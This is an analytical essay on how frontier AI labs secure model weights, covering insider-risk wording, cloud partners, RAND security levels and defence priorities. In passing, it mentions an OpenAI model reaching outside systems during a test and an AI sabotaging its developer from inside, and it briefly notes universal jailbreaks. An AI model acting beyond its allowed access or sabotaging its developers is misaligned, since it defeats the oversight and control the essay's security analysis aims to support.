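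In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to harden ASL-3 systems against non-state attackers and to provide some defence against states. In Version 2.0, from October 2024, it replaced this promise with lists of attackers in and out of scope. In a footnote, it promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) kept that wording.

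Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the promise to "basic" insider risk and excluded both sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Unlike the old footnote, the new one excludes an engineer with access to the weights who decides to sell a copy without any state's involvement.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the model, so they hardly change the risk. The same standard also applied to models that could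 automate a junior researcher's work. For those models, Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

The first argument is reasonable if a dishonest employee would keep the weights or sell them to one buyer. It is weaker if the employee would publish them, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA weights. One public leak of a dangerous model would let many people use it without safeguards, which is what Anthropic wants to prevent. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is much more likely, but the changelog gives no estimate of either probability.

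Some critics suspected that Anthropic changed the footnote because it could not meet the old wording in time. The timing is only weak evidence for this, since a company checking its controls just before activating a standard is also likely to notice unclear wording. Outsiders could not check, because Anthropic had not published an independent test against the old wording.

Version 2.0 had also removed protection against two cheaper kinds of attack, "scaled attacks" and distillation, from the lower standard, ASL-2. Anthropic again based the decision on harm, explaining that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. ASL-2 still included a promise to stop most opportunistic attackers, but no separate promise about scaled attacks.

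### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' computers, including those of Amazon and Google. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a web forum, argues that this put the company in breach of its own policy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Weights are at most as secure as the company that provides the computers.
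2. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and a provider could have such a team.
3. Anthropic is unlikely to be able to resist a team whose company runs the machines.
4. So Anthropic is probably breaking its promise.

An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 revision had put this threat out of scope. The critic answered that "insider" does not normally mean anyone at any company Anthropic works with. If it did, the chief executives of rival AI developers could count as insiders with authorised access to Claude's weights because their companies host the model.

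The employee then said that partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights are in scope, and had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. But the employee did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, and said this judgement was for others at the company to make. The two did not reach agreement. The critic still doubted that Anthropic was protected against data-centre managers and executives, and thought that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive.

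Anthropic's published rules give some support to the employee's claim. They require outside partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, access records, and approval before anyone deploys a model. But a requirement is weaker evidence than a test of the partner's data centre, and the public has seen no such test.

The policy's footnote also differs from the employee's explanation. It excludes people with access to "systems that process model weights", while the employee excluded only those with authorised access to the weights themselves. A technician who services the servers every day but isn't authorised to access the weights is therefore out of scope under the footnote but in scope under the employee's explanation. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by stating which it means.

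A large cloud company is also hard to rank on a single scale of attackers. It is not a state, but it has more engineers than many intelligence services and already controls the building where the weights are stored. Its main disadvantage as an attacker is that it would lose a lot if the theft were discovered.

### Anthropic's policy since version 3

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers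 with the weakest protections will set the pace.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, ties security to what a model can do. Three of its thresholds deal with theft:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Stop individuals and fairly small teams; take precautions against opportunistic theft |
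| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Stop well-resourced teams, probably with security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete research projects on extreme security; record all critical AI development and search the records for threats | Stop even teams backed by top states, probably with security roughly at SL4; separately, stop malicious insiders with the highest access |

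The recommendations for outside attackers are ordered by the attackers' capability, from small teams to top states. The last row has a separate requirement for insiders, which covers everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic evidently does not assume that security against top states would also protect against its own staff.

The RAND level in that row looks low, since a model that can automate AI research is a likely target for a top-priority state operation, and defending against one calls for SL5. Anthropic explains that the necessary security depends on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so the level could fall if rival states joined one.

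The bigger gap is between the last two columns, because Anthropic recommends SL4 but does not promise to reach it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, since the company has to make a good argument for safety but also decides whether the argument is good. The policy provides for outside reviewers to comment publicly on some of the company's risk reports, which makes a poor argument harder to hide, but the reviewers have no veto.

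Anthropic (2026) lists more specific goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October. By January 2027 it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. By July 2027 it wants to have made most of a long list of security improvements, a goal that now includes the physical security of data centres. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, they might reach the highest threshold months before the July deadline.

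Anthropic's plans for defending against the best-resourced states are still mostly experimental. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a project to find out how the company would work under "extreme security practices". The team built prototype environments and measured how much they would slow people down, but did not focus on matching physical security. Anthropic has begun using some of the controls, but warns that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

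### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

The other large developers name fewer kinds of attacker. Of these, Google DeepMind follows RAND most closely. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Version 3.1 added "Security Level 2+". This suggests Google found that SL2, the level for professional opportunists, did not do enough about employees, as RAND's critics would expect.

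OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the kinds of safeguards the company expects to need against its most serious risks and how it will show that they are sufficient. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the April 2025 version for lacking, among other things, a discussion of which attackers OpenAI planned to resist and which it did not, like the one in Anthropic's policy, and a plan for at least having the option of SL5. Without that discussion, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI ranks attackers on one scale or several.

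New rules push companies to be more specific. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European code calls for signatories to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. It lists insiders separately, so one promise is not assumed to cover both groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

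eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards. These changes followed a test in which one of OpenAI's own models had reached outside systems, so the company was responding to a threat that a list of human attackers would not include.

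Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) restricts access to a high-risk model to a core research team, with protections against hacking and theft. For a critical-risk model, it restricts access to a small number of experts and asks for as much protection as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. It does not rank the possible thieves. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) promises that the company's security is sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It separately mentions measures against large-scale distillation, which defences around the weights do almost nothing to stop.

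| Company | Attackers named | Link to RAND's levels | Insiders and other threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4, 2026) | From small teams to top states, depending on the model | SL4, as a recommendation for the industry | Separate recommendation on insiders, up to the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1, 2026) | Level 2+ adds well-resourced non-state attackers | Levels follow RAND's goals but not its lists of measures | Level 2+ also adds insiders |
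| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, 2025) | Too few, according to its critic | No plan for SL5, according to the same critic | Tighter controls on its own models from August 2026 |
| Meta (2025) | None ranked | None | Access limited to a small group |
| xAI (2025) | Motivated non-state attackers | None | Measures against distillation |

The Meta and xAI texts predate the AI-driven attacks of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what either company does now. The policies in the table also contain little about suppliers. Anthropic's ASL-3 documents go furthest, with vendor reviews, checks on outside software and a requirement that partners have equivalent controls.

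### Outside assessments

Independent reviewers have generally found the frameworks weak. The 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

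These scores measure how well a document handles risk in general, including how a company defines acceptable risk and who makes decisions. A company's security could be much better or worse than the quality of its document suggests. The 2026 International AI Safety Report counted twelve companies that had published or updated such frameworks during 2025, and noted that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary. Neither project tested security by trying to break into a company's systems.

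Tests of real systems would be much better evidence. Anthropic says it hires outside experts to simulate attacks, and that auditors suggested important improvements to an early design of its ASL-3 controls. The detailed results are not public, partly for the good reason that they would help attackers, so readers mostly have to judge security from the wording of the promises.

### What a promise about one attacker implies about another

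If a developer correctly promised that a state's operation against its weights would fail, then by the inclusion argument a weaker outsider limited to the same routes and the same number of attempts would fail too. But none of the policies described here includes that promise for top-priority state operations. The closest is a recommendation that Anthropic makes to the industry but does not commit to meeting alone.

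A promise to install a particular measure supports a narrower conclusion. If a company says it has limited outbound transfers, readers can expect the limit to slow anyone who sends the weights over the restricted connection. They can't conclude anything about a copy on a partner's machines or an employee who carries out a disk.

A promise to protect against stronger attackers does not necessarily cover weaker insiders. Under ASL-3, the developer promises protection against organised cybercrime groups, which have far more people and money than a single engineer, but the policy explicitly excludes an engineer who can request access to the weights.

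Lists that depend on attackers' skill can also go out of date. When Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups able to build novel attacks with zero-days, it assumed that such groups were rare. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic now expects more attackers, "from lone wolves to organized entities", to use AI for more sophisticated attacks. Anthropic has promised to stop ordinary criminal gangs. If these gangs can soon build novel attacks, they will have a skill that was a reason for excluding other groups from the ASL-3 standard, and Anthropic would have to strengthen its defences or narrow its promise.

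A company that promises to defend against weaker attackers may still leave simple routes open. Anthropic designed ASL-3 partly to stop people with basic scientific training from getting help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters that block such help did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access, but many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even what Anthropic calls "CB-1 threat actors", apparently the less skilled of the weapon-makers it plans for. The contractors could use the model but did not have its weights, so a transfer limit or an isolated weight store would not have closed this gap.

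## Whether to build basic or top-tier defences first

The coverage assumption matters because developers have limited money and staff, so they can't install everything on RAND's lists at once and have to choose an order. If top-tier defences also stopped weaker attackers, a developer could start with those. Otherwise, starting with them would leave it open to ordinary attackers for the years they take to build, and perhaps afterwards.

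### RAND's order of work

RAND advised organisations to get the measures at one level working well before paying for the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. By its figures, the security team may be one person at SL1, while SL3 requires at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. SL4 requires about 100, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level hacking operations. A team of two dozen that tries to run an SL4 programme will probably run it badly and neglect its other work.

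Some basic work also has to come first for practical reasons. At SL2, a developer gathers its copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored servers. RAND called this a prerequisite for many other controls, since a developer can't move every copy into an enclave without knowing where the copies are.

RAND made an exception for organisations that have to move up several security levels within a few years. They may need to identify the advanced measures that take longest and start them while still working on the lower levels.

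OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, may still be in the middle of RAND's scale. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below security level 3 (SL3), according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) covered similar findings, and ynet added that stronger security could cost the companies a lot. The sources for the rating are unnamed, and a single rating for a whole company may hide large differences between its systems. If the rating is right, then under RAND's rule, both companies should finish SL3, including its defences against insiders, before paying for most of SL4.

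Small teams can also find openings. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI.

### Buildings, chips and staff

The SL5 Task Force bases its case for starting now on measures that developers must plan years ahead, the kind that RAND made an exception for. Thiergart and colleagues limited the first version of their draft standard to these measures. They want developers to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029.

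Shielding is much easier to put into a new building than to add to a finished one, and a chip's security features have to be designed in from the start. Vetting staff also takes time, and a company first needs people to do it and lawyers to work out what each state allows. The SL5 Task Force includes data centre operators and chip providers partly because a laboratory cannot do most of this alone.

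Suppose that SL2, SL3 and SL4 each take a year to get working well, and that a shielded building takes three years. (These numbers are invented.) A developer that does everything in order is ready after six years, while one that starts the building straight away could be ready after three.

But being able to switch on SL5 later doesn't protect the weights now, while the enclave is empty. Six months is also a long time to wait once a developer decides that it needs one.

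Building early also means guessing how developers will train models several years from now. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the draft's limits on traffic between enclaves may make it infeasible to spread one training run across distant data centres. As a speculative workaround, they suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. A developer that commits to a site now could end up with a secure building that is unsuitable for its next model.

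### Nevo's national sprint

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the US government pay for much of the slow work. The White House would coordinate several agencies over two to three years, with projects on hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. The shared operations would include quarterly exercises in which government teams attack important AI systems with the methods a capable state would use.

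For facilities, Nevo recommends a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch, and finally full-scale construction. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through public-private partnerships, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. In an emergency, the pilots could also house models that turn out, after training, to need the strongest protection. Building the pilots first limits the cost of a bad design because engineers can find its faults before full-scale construction.

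Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not spend enough on security on their own. First, they bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily while its rivals don't puts itself at a disadvantage. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise argue that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

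These reasons are stronger for top-tier defences than for basic ones. A developer that loses customer records or source code to criminals suffers much of the damage itself, so it already has good reason to pay for secure logins. If the government paid for the buildings and companies paid for the basics, this would ease the conflict between the two but not remove it, because the government and the companies would compete for the same few specialists.

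Nevo expects the sprint to protect AI systems from "the overwhelming majority of threat actors". Much of the protection against ordinary attackers would come from the plan's software audits, staff screening and access controls, so the claim does not rely on the coverage assumption or require isolated buildings to stop everyone.

### What follows from the experts' disagreement

RAND's experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed only over details at SL3. Their views on stopping the most capable attackers ranged from believing that SL3 is enough against everyone to believing that nothing can stop a top-priority state operation.

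The case for building SL5 first depends on SL3 being too weak and a much stronger system still being able to work. If SL3 is enough, everything spent on SL4 and SL5 is wasted. If nothing can stop a top-priority state operation, SL5 fails at its main purpose, though it may still stop lesser state operations. The view between these extremes is plausible, and RAND's framework relies on it, but a developer should not treat it as settled. Basic defences are worth the money on almost any of these views.

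The experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people may have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

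Another of RAND's suggestions shows why the number matters. Each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, with a fixed maximum of, say, 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 would need 40 months to take a 2-terabyte file. With 500 accounts, the same theft would take four months. RAND also advised designers to assume that a thief may need only a tenth of the file or less, since a compressed or partial copy can still be useful. If a tenth is enough, 50 accounts would need four months, and 500 could take it within one month's quota.

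The experts who wanted few people to have access and those who wanted many could both be right, depending on what that access allows. A researcher who can only send questions to a model adds much less risk than one who can read the weights file. RAND thought that tighter software interfaces would ease the conflict considerably.

### Whether strict controls push staff into workarounds

A control that people bypass provides little protection, and the strictest controls give people the most reason to bypass them. RAND seems to have expected this. It warned that two-person approval for changes to sensitive code must not be possible to bypass, whether through a "force submit" option or direct access to the files. It also recommended enforcing rules through software wherever possible, so that security does not depend on people remembering to comply.

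Some of the pressure comes from legitimate research. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings does not fit its SL3 rules because it has full access to the weights. Researchers who lose a tool they use every day will ask for exceptions, and a busy security team may grant too many.

Some people in the insider cases worked around security rules. Several of Snowden's colleagues gave him their credentials, and CIA developers shared administrator passwords. These are individual cases from two agencies, with no comparison between strict and loose rules. The CIA's development network was also one of the least controlled places in the agency, so password sharing there is poor evidence that strict rules cause evasion. A better test would compare similar teams under stricter and looser rules, and count both the rule-breaking and the work each team finished.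 In prototype environments, Anthropic measured how much extreme security practices slow people down, but that answers only part of the question.

### Starving the basics or forcing them

Top-tier projects can leave basic defences short of staff by taking the same people. An engineer who spends a year designing an enclave can't spend that time finding forgotten test accounts. The CIA was slow to monitor its specialist networks partly because of how it allocated resources, although nobody has shown that top-tier defences took the money. The danger is smaller when the work needs different people, or only a few of them. Shielding a room takes builders rather than the staff who manage passwords, and a letter to a chip maker about future security features takes few staff.

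Supporters of building top-tier defences first can answer that doing so forces a developer to do the basics properly. To build an enclave, a developer has to list every copy of the weights, every program that touches them and every person who needs access. Anthropic's work on transfer limits supports this a little, since it also made intruders easier to detect.

The effect is strongest near the weights and weaker elsewhere, because a developer can build an enclave without checking logins in departments such as sales. It is unreliable even for the people closest to the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for extensive screening of employees with access to the weights every six months. The draft SL5 standard calls for repeat screening of weight custodians only every 13 months, alongside intensive monitoring of their work. A developer that followed the SL5 schedule would therefore fall short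 of the SL3 screening requirement. The monitoring may or may not make up for the longer gap.

### What the field ranked as important and as cost-effective

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, helps to show how differently experts can rank work when they take effort into account. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society attended a workshop and rated the importance of possible projects, 68 in all. Seven others rated how much effort each would take, and researchers counted how many serious efforts already existed. They then calculated:

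cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The two published top-ten lists share only two entries, which are sharing information about threats and incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Some of the scores are far apart:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
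| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Government help with background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Specifications for top-tier simulated attacks | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub for security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Confidential computing scored about five times as high as the guidance hub for importance, but about a hundredth as high for cost-effectiveness. Audits scored well on both measures. They had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, although the published priorities list them only under importance. This result is useful for a developer that is unsure how good its defences are, because an audit can find missing basic defences as well as faults in an advanced system.

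The exact ranks deserve little weight. The researchers converted the experts' ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to scores of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If one of fourteen experts changes a rating from 4 to 5, the average rises by 6.4 points, more than the gap between the deterrence strategy and confidential computing. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells simulated attacks and audits and that helped design the study. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with the conflict in mind.

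The formula also gives a lower score to work that many groups are already doing. That makes sense for a funder looking for neglected projects, but a developer has to protect its own weights however many others are working on the same technology. Neither list mentions giving every employee a hardware key, because a company can simply buy them. The lists are therefore better evidence about what the field should develop than about what one company should install first.

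### A developer with a fixed budget

A developer that sells access to its best model and also uses it for its own research might have the budget for either an isolated enclave or two cheaper programmes. The first programme would harden logins across the company by requiring hardware keys for every account, including contractors' and test accounts, and by removing old accounts and unnecessary permissions. The second would monitor for insider threats, using signs of unusual computer use and reports from colleagues.

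| Threat | Isolated enclave | Login hardening | Insider monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen password | Protects the copy inside, but not the copy that serves customers | The most direct defence | May notice odd use of the account |
| Criminals scanning for unfixed software | Puts the machines inside out of reach | Little help | Little help |
| Employee authorised to use the weights | Slows copying and requires a second person | Little help, because the login is genuine | May notice in time |
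| State with unknown software flaws | The strongest of the three, for the copy inside | Can fail if the flaw bypasses the login | May notice the intruder later |
| Theft of data held by a supplier | No help | Little help | No help |
| Bulk copying of the model's answers | No help for the public model | Little help | No help |

This developer should probably start with the logins and the monitoring. The copy that serves customers has to stay outside the enclave, so a thief could target that copy instead. Hardware keys also start to protect accounts as soon as staff receive them, whereas the enclave protects nothing until it is finished. The company must still secure the last few accounts, since intruders got into Microsoft through a single neglected test account.

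The case for monitoring is weaker than the case for logins, but still reasonable. RAND cited a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where courts convicted employees of stealing data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure leaves out thieves who were never caught, so the share for all thefts may be lower. Some members of Teixeira's unit noticed worrying behaviour but chose not to report him, so the programme also needs a way to report concerns to someone outside the employee's own team.

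Before it pays for construction, the developer can still keep the option of building the enclave by telling chip makers what it will need, looking for a suitable site and reducing the number of copies of the weights. If the government built secure facilities, the developer might be able to rent space in one.

The choice would change if the developer kept its best model entirely in-house. An enclave could then hold every copy, and if the model could automate AI research, a state would have a strong reason to steal it. If the developer's logins were already well secured, it should probably spend its next dollar on the enclave. A developer with weak logins would still have to fix them first, because the enclave's security depends partly on work done outside it.
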